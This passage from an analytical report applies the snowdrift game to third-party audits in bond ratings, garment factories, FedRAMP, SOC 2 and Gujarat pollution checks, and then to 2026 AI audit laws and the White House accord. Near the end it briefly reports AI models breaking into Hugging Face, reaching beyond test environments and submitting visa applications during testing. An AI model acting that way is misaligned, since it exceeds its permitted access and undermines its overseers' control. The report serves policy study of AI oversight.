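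The four years between the two switches provide unusually good evidence on how payment affects ratings. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

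The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 money. Because they used Moody's rating of the same bond as a benchmark, a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the result. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds where the agency could expect a higher fee or the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

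Comparing two agencies' ratings can't show which agency was right, and S&P might previously have been too strict. But becoming more accurate wouldn't obviously require S&P to give higher ratings only where the conflict of interest was larger. The relationship between the two agencies' ratings also differed for municipal bonds. A 1974 report, which Smith and Wright summarise, suggested that S&P rated issuers of these bonds somewhat higher than Moody's did.

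Having issuers pay solves the free rider problem but gives them influence over the rating, and regulation can make this second problem worse. Smith and Wright report the legal scholar Frank Partnoy's argument that the SEC's 1975 rule protected the main agencies from competition, so they could keep selling ratings even as the information in them became less valuable. The economic historian Richard Sylla thinks the focus on conflicts of interest is too harsh because it overlooks how much the agencies' analysts have contributed. In the snowdrift game, a rule that requires a rating gives the issuer a private gain from having one, even if nobody learns anything from it.

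### One factory, several brands

Clothing brands often buy from the same factories, so one safety inspection can serve several brands. A brand that pays for an inspection also helps competitors that use the factory, unless it keeps the report to itself.

Felipe Caro and three colleagues modelled this choice in 2018 with two buyers and one supplier. The buyers can audit the supplier independently, audit separately and exchange reports, or share the cost of a joint audit. If they exchange reports or audit jointly, both penalise a supplier that fails. In the model, the supplier complies more under joint audits than when each buyer audits and penalises it independently. This is partly because of the collective penalty, which has no equivalent in the snowdrift game.

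The basic game also gives a reason to prefer a joint audit, since at least one inspection happens more often when two brands split the cost than when each pays in full. But that prediction assumes the brands decide separately. A contract that commits them to an inspection raises the inspection rate to 100%.

Brands made such a contract after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013, killing more than 1,100 people. Auditors had checked working conditions in at least two of the factories inside but hadn't examined the building's structure.

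The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh was a legally binding agreement between clothing brands and trade unions. More than 200 brands eventually signed it, and it covered more than 1,600 factories. Each brand paid according to how much clothing it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. The accord's own engineers inspected every covered factory for fire, electrical and structural hazards and published the results.

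This arrangement removed the main decision in the snowdrift game, because each signatory owed its fee regardless and couldn't save money by waiting for another brand to order an inspection. It also gave factories a stronger reason to consent to inspections. A factory could turn away one brand's inspector and sell to someone else, but if it refused the accord's inspectors or failed to make repairs, it risked losing all the signatories as customers.

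Other brands could still free-ride by reading the published reports or buying from factories that the accord had made safer. Some of the largest, including Walmart and Gap, instead set up a separate inspection programme with other mostly North American companies. They objected to parts of the accord, so the fee may not have been their only reason for staying out. Both programmes started only after a disaster had embarrassed many brands at once, so they are poor evidence that companies will pool their money before anything goes wrong.

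### Finding a sponsor for a cloud service

The US government's approval system for cloud computing comes closer to a real volunteer's dilemma. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), set up in 2011, checks whether cloud services are secure enough for federal agencies. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, quotes FedRAMP's principle as "do once, use many times".

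Traditionally, a company that wanted to sell a cloud service to the government had to hire an accredited outside assessor to test the service's security and find an agency to sponsor it. The sponsor reviewed the assessment and issued the first authorisation, and other agencies could then reuse the same evidence to issue their own. Companies could also apply to a joint board of officials from three departments, but the board accepted only some applicants and later closed.

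Sponsoring is costly, and any agency that wants the service benefits if another agency sponsors it. If 24 large agencies wanted the same service and sponsoring cost each of them 40% of its benefit, each would volunteer only 3.9% of the time in the full-cost equilibrium. By this new calculation, the service would have no sponsor 38% of the time.

Companies also told GAO that finding a sponsor was difficult, and agencies said they lacked the money and staff to act as sponsors. Estimates of the cost of an authorisation ranged from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, partly because agencies and companies calculated it differently. FedRAMP (2025) quotes an industry group, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, as saying that several agencies sponsor none of the cloud services they use and rely on other departments for sponsorship and continuous monitoring.

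If the Alliance is right, some agencies regularly free-ride while others do the work, which looks more like fixed roles than agencies choosing afresh each time. The Alliance represents companies that want faster approvals, so it has an interest in blaming reluctant agencies. But the agencies' answers to GAO also suggest that sponsors were scarce.

Free-riding explains only part of the delay. Much of it came from a shortage of reviewers in FedRAMP's central office, which would have existed even if every agency had been eager to sponsor. At the start of the 2025 fiscal year, nearly 90 services were waiting for authorisation, and the programme planned to complete only 50. It had approved a little more than 350 services in 13 years, or about 27 a year. After FedRAMP moved nearly all its staff to the backlog, it completed 131 authorisations under the traditional process in one year.

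Agencies do reuse one another's work. In the same year, they issued 350 new authorisations based on existing approvals, or about 2.7 for every newly authorised service. This ratio isn't the average number of agencies using each service, because agencies could also reuse approvals from earlier years. Outsiders can't easily track reuse since then, because FedRAMP (2026) stopped publishing the figures on 17 July 2026.

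Reuse still takes some work for the agencies that wait. Each must issue its own authorisation and make sure that the service has the required protections. In the snowdrift game, by contrast, the driver who stays in the car does nothing.

Agencies also sometimes do without an approval. GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) found that 15 of 24 agencies didn't always use the programme, even as the number of authorisations rose from 390 to 926 in about two years. In the 2024 report, nine agencies said they were using cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation, although the White House budget office requires it. Some agencies can therefore use a service that nobody has sponsored, which in the snowdrift game would mean driving around the drift. Some customers likewise use unaudited AI models, which lowers the benefit of an audit to each of them.

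FedRAMP's solution is to make sponsors unnecessary. In 2025, it began testing a faster process called 20x, in which the programme itself can approve a service. By the end of September, it had received 27 applications and authorised 13. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* concludes that removing the sponsor made the programme accessible to services that help organisations manage security and compliance, the largest category of applicants. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was widely available. FedRAMP has also proposed letting services use the traditional process without a sponsor.

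This removes the volunteer's dilemma among agencies, but the company still has to satisfy an assessor. It also makes the central office more important. In September 2025, FedRAMP said its biggest risk was hiring and keeping enough qualified staff.

### SOC 2 reports

Companies that buy cloud services also often want the same check on a shared supplier, but this is usually arranged without a central office. The supplier buys a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines how the supplier protects customers' data, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the supplier's controls on a particular date, and a Type II report also covers how well they worked over a period of months.

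The supplier typically gives the report to customers under a confidentiality agreement, so one examination can serve all of them. Because the reports are confidential, there is no public record for calculating what share of suppliers buy an examination.

A supplier can save money by buying one report that replaces many separate security reviews. Suppose the report costs $50,000, and 200 customers would otherwise each ask the supplier to complete a review. If each review takes $500 of staff time, the report saves the supplier $100,000, not counting any new business it wins. That saving exceeds the cost, so the supplier buys the report whatever its rivals do. Customers who read it without paying are free-riding in a sense, but the supplier wants them to because each one saves it another review.

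The confidentiality agreements prevent a supplier's report from reassuring the general public and limit how much rivals can learn from it. AI companies could use a similar arrangement to give large customers more detail than they publish, but people who aren't customers would learn little.

A report that satisfies one group of readers may also be of little use to another. According to FedRAMP's recap, no participants in the first 20x pilot were interested in actively reusing assessments such as SOC 2. FedRAMP has since proposed accepting them for an entry-level approval. According to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process*, a company could submit a SOC 2 Type II report if it also showed how the results matched a subset of FedRAMP's own security indicators. So even when two audits check the security of the same service, replacing one with the other takes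 some work to match their results.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The evidence so far comes from comparing markets before and after a change, and other things changed at the same time. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the economists worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years.

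Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollution in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the regulator. The rules were strict on paper, limiting an auditor to three years in a row at the same factory and allowing the regulator to strike off anyone who filed false reports.

In practice, many auditors seem to have skipped the measurements. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one would have cost considerably more for most of them. The trial's researchers sent independent engineers to measure pollution at the same places. Auditors working under the usual system reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, while the engineers found that 59% did.

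The trial covered 473 factories, about half of which went into the reformed system. It changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more, from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

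Under the usual system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The reforms reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the reformed one. The improvement therefore came mainly from the change in incentives, not from more honest auditors joining the scheme.

The reforms didn't eliminate false reports. In the reformed group, auditors still reported 39% of the smoke readings as just below the limit, while the engineers found 14% there.

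Average pollution in the reformed group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and the dirtiest factories made the largest reductions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, and it sometimes cut off their electricity or water. Honest reports could therefore lead to severe penalties for these factories, which gave them a reason to pollute less. Honest reports might not have this effect in a market where evaluators' findings seldom lead to a documented response, as the Belfer Center study suggests is the case for AI.

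The researchers introduced the reforms together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the reforms depend on one another. For example, a factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody rechecked the readings, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

The experiment tested audit quality rather than how many factories hired auditors, because the law already required them to. In the first year, 70% of factories in the reformed group submitted an audit report, compared with 74% in the other group. In the second year, the figures were 70% and 64%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so paying for audits from a central fund doesn't seem to have increased their number.

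Factories that didn't submit a report often said the rule didn't apply to them, and others had closed or chose to risk a penalty. A fee of a few hundred dollars may have mattered little to them. Still, the result fits METR's experience with AI developers, few of which have shared non-public information with it even though it charges them nothing.

Gujarat's regulator later made random assignment part of the official system through guidelines issued in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

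### From chance to rules

In these markets, contracts, commercial incentives or regulators largely settled who would arrange the inspection. The next table lists the main arrangements.

| Market | Who pays or sponsors | How often | What settles the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company accounts before 1934 | The audited company | Under 30% of companies in 1900, about 80% in 1933 | Companies' need to convince investors |
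| Bond ratings | Investors, then issuers from the 1970s | Around 1970, both main agencies rated 60% of bonds by value | Issuers' savings on interest, and rules that require ratings |
| Bangladesh accord | Brands, through a common fund | Every covered factory | A binding contract with pooled fees |
| FedRAMP | An agency sponsor, with a newer route that needs none | 131 traditional authorisations and 350 reuses in fiscal 2025 | Increasingly, a central office |
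| SOC 2 | The supplier | No official count | The supplier's savings and sales |
| Gujarat pollution audits | The factory, or a central fund in the trial | 64–74% of factories in the trial | A legal requirement |

Audits of company accounts and SOC 2 audits are the closest to AI audits in who pays and what the inspection covers. In both, the audited company controls the records and gains most from a good report. One important difference from AI audits is who bears the risk. Shareholders pay for an audit through their company and lose money if its accounts are false. Many of the people a dangerous AI model could harm own no shares in its developer and buy nothing from it, so neither investors nor customers will demand as much checking as the public might want.

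A bond issuer can gain a lot from a good rating because investors act on it, and the issuer can estimate how much interest a better rating will save. An AI developer might one day get a similar saving from cheaper insurance or easier borrowing, but only if insurers and lenders offered clearly better terms to audited companies. That saving would also give developers a stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor, as bond issuers seem to have had.

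The accord's pooled fees resemble the proposed AI audit fund. But the accord relied on buyers who could move their orders to another factory. Customers of frontier models have only a few developers to choose from, so one company's threat to leave would probably have little effect. Governments are larger customers, and Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audits in their purchasing requirements, particularly for AI systems in areas such as health and defence.

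FedRAMP added ChatGPT to its list of priority AI services in September 2025, but its approvals cover the security of the cloud service, not whether the model might deceive its users or help someone build a weapon. Approvals that covered those risks would also go out of date sooner. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. An agency that reused another agency's AI audit six months later might be relying on a report about a model the developer had already replaced.

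## Laws and pledges: what happens when hiring stops being a free choice

Frontier developers have mostly decided for themselves whether to let outside evaluators in. In 2026, new laws and public pledges began to make it harder for them to refuse.

In the game, let *F* be what a company loses by not hiring an auditor, whether through a fine or political embarrassment. If each company pays in full, hiring breaks even when

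(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1) = (*c* − *F*)/*b*.

A penalty for refusing therefore works like a private gain from hiring. If *F* exceeds *c*, every company hires, while a smaller penalty still allows free-riding. The examples below use six companies and a *c*/*b* of 0.4 unless stated otherwise. Calculations without a named source are new.

### Europe's exception for similar models

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to companies that choose to sign it. As GovAI quotes the code, they must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A signatory can do without them only if it shows that its model is comparably safe to one that has already been assessed, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

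The first exception allows one audit to serve several models, which also affects who pays. When companies decide in turn in the snowdrift game, the last one hires an auditor because nobody else is left to do it. Under the exception, the first company to release a new kind of model has to hire because it has nothing to compare the model with. Later companies might be able to point to that assessment, which would give them a reason to wait.

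Rivals probably can't rely on each other's assessments very often, because showing that two models are comparably safe takes detailed knowledge of both. A developer has that knowledge of its own earlier models but seldom of a competitor's. The exception is therefore most useful when a company updates a model it has already had assessed.

This makes a hiring rate harder to calculate. If outsiders had evaluated only the first of seven models that Anthropic released between April and September 2026, and the other six had qualified for the exception, the rate would have been 14%. That is close to the 17% in the mixed equilibrium, but the company would have followed the code without relying on a rival.

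The second exception allows for the shortage of evaluators, but it weakens the rule most when demand for them is highest. If every signatory looks for an evaluator at the same time, some may not find one, and the exception then lets them go ahead anyway. A company that would rather avoid an evaluation also has little reason to search hard.

### A duty to hire in Illinois

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

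The audit requirement covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028 or 90 days after first meeting these thresholds, whichever is later, a company must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

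A company that doesn't get the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The maximum for a first violation exceeds the $300,000–600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an audit at their lowest assurance level, but not the starting price of the next level. It is only 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company the law covers. A company that expected very damaging findings might find it cheaper to pay the penalty, although openly breaking an AI safety law would presumably hurt its reputation too.

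The law does not take audits of other developers into account. Each company must hire its own auditor, so the law treats an audit as something that mainly concerns one company, as the market has so far.

However, one audit may be able to satisfy two governments, much as one agency's FedRAMP approval can serve another agency. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets a company comply by following a designated federal law if the federal audits are substantially equivalent or stricter.

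The same version bars a company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the audit's results. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest.

### Rules for auditors in California and Virginia

In September 2026, California passed two laws that regulate AI auditors without requiring developers to hire one. SB 813 creates a system for the state to recognise "independent verification organizations" that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. Its companion, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Unregistered auditors may not offer or conduct AI audits, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that helped lawmakers with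 several of these measures.

Recognition should make an auditor's report more believable, which would raise *b*. If it made an audit worth 25% more to every company, *c*/*b* would fall from 0.4 to 0.32. The contribution rate would rise from 17% to 20%, and the provision rate from 67% to 75%. But registration might raise *c*, at least at first, if some of the few experienced evaluators charge more to cover the paperwork or choose not to register.

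Virginia's HB 797, which became law in April 2026, orders a state commission to study whether independent verification organisations would be feasible and useful. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. Until then, the study gives developers no new reason to hire an auditor.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would require audits and license the auditors. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four other sponsors on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Kalkar and colleagues still listed it among proposed laws in November.

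The audit requirement would apply to "very large" developers. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* gives the thresholds as $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. These companies would have to use a licensed verifier at least every six months and give it timely access to unredacted material. A verifier would have to show technical competence and independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and could lose it if it stopped being independent.

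The possible penalties are much larger than in Illinois. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day in the part of the bill on transparency and incident reports. If a missed assessment carried the same penalty, six months without one could cost a company about $180 million. Few companies would risk that to avoid an audit, even one that cost several million dollars.

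OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the audit requirement. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessments.

That is hard to explain in the basic game. If a law made all six companies hire, each would get *b* − *c*, or 0.6*b*. Each already gets that much in the full-cost mixed equilibrium, so no company would have a reason to lobby for the law. A company would do better if a rival did the hiring.

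OpenAI may gain from an audit requirement in ways that the basic game leaves out. It already works with outside evaluators, so a requirement would add less to its costs than to those of a rival that doesn't. If one careless developer can discredit the whole industry, OpenAI also benefits when every developer has an auditor, as in a weakest-link game. It might also prefer one set of rules, and the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* says the bill would create a uniform national standard to prevent a patchwork of state regulations.

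### From one pledge to six

While the bill waited in committee in September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators employee-like access too. GovAI notes that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also expressed general support for the idea.

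On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. (The White House's later statements list SpaceX in place of xAI.) The accord sets out four layers of checks:

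- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord creates no legal obligation, though Trump called it morally binding. According to its text, laws or regulations might eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets this as leaving open the possibility of tougher federal rules.

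According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Meta's Mark Zuckerberg proposed the accord and circulated the draft. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the chief executives agreed on it, but neither company signed. The accord set no penalties or timeline.

Deadlines followed in December, after the six companies met the administration's AI task force. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House as saying the companies would form an internal team and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. They are also to announce a plan for technical controls by that day. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review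 their compliance by then.

As of early December, the six companies had promised to hire auditors, and the deadline was still weeks away. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta already used outside evaluators, so the pledge could make the most visible difference at SpaceX and Nvidia.

### Six out of six

If all six companies keep their promise and always hire auditors, the mixed equilibrium fits their behavior only if audits are free. This is true even if the companies that hire split the cost.

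The six companies could also have all hired auditors by coincidence, since companies that each hire with a probability below 100% will sometimes all hire at once. The next table shows how cheap audits would have to be for this to be at all likely.

| Chance that all six hire | Contribution rate | Required *c*/*b* | Required value of a $1 million audit to each company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 45,000 | 17% | 0.4 | $2.5 million |
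| 5% | 61% | 0.009 | $107 million |
| 50% | 89% | 0.000015 | $65 billion |
| 95% | 99% | 0.00000000004 | $22 quadrillion |

Six out of six is arguably the wrong count, because it leaves out the companies that didn't sign. If Microsoft and Amazon count as refusals, six of eight companies agreed to hire. For the mixed equilibrium to predict that rate, a $1 million audit would need to be worth about $16 billion to each of the eight. Of the nine developers in the 2026 index, five signed, which lowers the required value to about $660 million. However, the accord came out of a White House lunch, so it is weak evidence of what Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba would have done if asked.

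A more basic problem with treating the accord as a draw from the mixed equilibrium is that the equilibrium assumes companies decide separately, but these six agreed on a text together.

If the six companies had been in a snowdrift game, they could have agreed on a single audit and shared its cost, which would have left each with about 0.93*b* on average. Six separate audits would leave each with only 0.6*b*, because five of them would be redundant. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so they could easily have discussed a rota or a joint audit. Each promised to hire an auditor instead, which suggests that the companies, or the White House, didn't think an audit of one company could substitute for an audit of another.

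### Following a rival or following events?

After Anthropic promised to host evaluators, OpenAI did the same, and within weeks four more companies had promised to bring in auditors. In the snowdrift game, Anthropic's promise would have given OpenAI no reason to follow, so these promises make audits look even more like strategic complements.

Either unravelling or a weakest-link game could produce this pattern, but so could companies responding separately to the same outside pressures. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Mascellino reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond test environments. Basu describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far. Kalkar and colleagues attribute Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises to growing public and political pressure.

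The pressure continued after the companies signed. In October, the new task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this first action was prompted by an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications during testing. The deadlines for hiring auditors then resulted from a meeting with the same task force.

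Shared pressure is therefore a good explanation for the timing, but it could make all six hire only if it fell on each company that didn't hire, so that *F* was greater than *c*. Suppose the incidents had instead made an audit of the industry ten times as valuable to every company. *c*/*b* would fall to 0.04 and the contribution rate would rise to 47%, but all six would hire together in only about 1% of rounds, because each company would still prefer to leave the job to a rival.

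Pressure of that kind may depend on what rivals do, since a politician can more easily criticise a company for having no auditor when its competitors all have one. Suppose a company without an auditor loses 0.1*b* for each rival that has one. If one rival has an auditor, staying out is worth 0.9*b* and hiring is worth 0.6*b*, so the company stays out. If all five rivals have one, staying out is worth 0.5*b*, less than the 0.6*b* from hiring, so the company hires.

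This version of the game has two kinds of pure equilibrium, one in which a single company hires and one in which all six do. A promise by one company wouldn't move the others from the first kind to the one where all six hire, but a joint agreement could. Shared pressure and strategic complements can therefore both belong to the same explanation.

Microsoft and Amazon are the best candidates for free-riders. They faced much the same political climate as the six signatories but declined to sign an accord that would bring auditors into other companies. As OpenAI's largest investor, Microsoft also benefits directly if an audit reassures people about OpenAI's models. But the accord covers much more than audits, and either company may have objected to another part of it or preferred its own arrangements.

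Better evidence may come when the pressure to hire auditors eases. If one company then lets its auditor's contract lapse and others soon do the same, audits are probably complements. If the others become more determined to keep their auditors, the situation would look more like a snowdrift game. If nobody reacts, each company probably has its own reasons for hiring, such as customers who insist on an audit.

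### From whether to hire to how good an audit to buy

A company that is required to hire an auditor can still buy the cheapest audit that meets the requirement and leave the thorough work to its rivals.

Suppose a basic audit costs 0.1*b* and satisfies the law but tells outsiders nothing useful. A thorough one costs 0.4*b*, and one thorough audit is enough to give every company the full benefit *b*. Since each company has to spend 0.1*b* in any case, it only has to decide whether to spend another 0.3*b*. The break-even condition is

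(1 − *p*)^5 = 0.3,

where *p* is now the probability that a company chooses the thorough audit.

| | No requirement | Any audit will do |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that hire an auditor | 17% | 100% |
| Companies that buy a thorough audit | 17% | 21% |
| Rounds with at least one thorough audit | 67% | 76% |
| Average spending by all six companies | 0.40*b* | 0.99*b* |

The official hiring rate rises to 100%, but almost four in five companies buy an audit that helps nobody. Total spending more than doubles, and nearly a quarter of rounds still have no thorough audit. These figures overstate the problem if a basic audit is somewhat useful, but they show why a full list of auditors may be misleading, as it was in Gujarat.

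The White House accord leaves companies a lot of freedom over how they are assessed. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai points out that it doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai's company sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter standards. But Krywko also found that nobody had yet settled what a rigorous audit of frontier AI involves, so the criticism doesn't depend on Desai alone.

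The deadlines leave similar gaps. Stan notes that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish, so a company can meet the 31 December deadline by signing a contract. And if an auditor's report goes only to the board committee, neither the public nor rival companies can learn much from it. The report would then no longer be a public good, which is the only reason rivals couldn't free-ride on it.

Illinois requires more. Auditors must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models and follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and the public gets at least a redacted report. However, the audit partly checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. The law lists topics the framework must cover but lets the company choose its own risk thresholds. A developer could make the audit easier to pass by promising less, which would make a clean report less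 meaningful than it appeared.

Raising the minimum standard would help by reducing what a company saves when it avoids a thorough audit. If the cheapest acceptable audit cost 0.3*b* instead of 0.1*b*, that saving would be only 0.1*b*. Even if the cheapest audit were still useless to outsiders, the share of companies buying thorough audits would rise from 21% to 37%, and at least one company would buy one in 94% of rounds. California's recognition scheme and the FRONTIER Act's licences could both raise the minimum, depending on how strict they are.

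Higher standards would also make the shortage of auditors worse, particularly when six companies have the same deadline. Companies that already work with METR or Apollo Research have an advantage, and a company that starts looking for an auditor in late December may have to take whoever is available.
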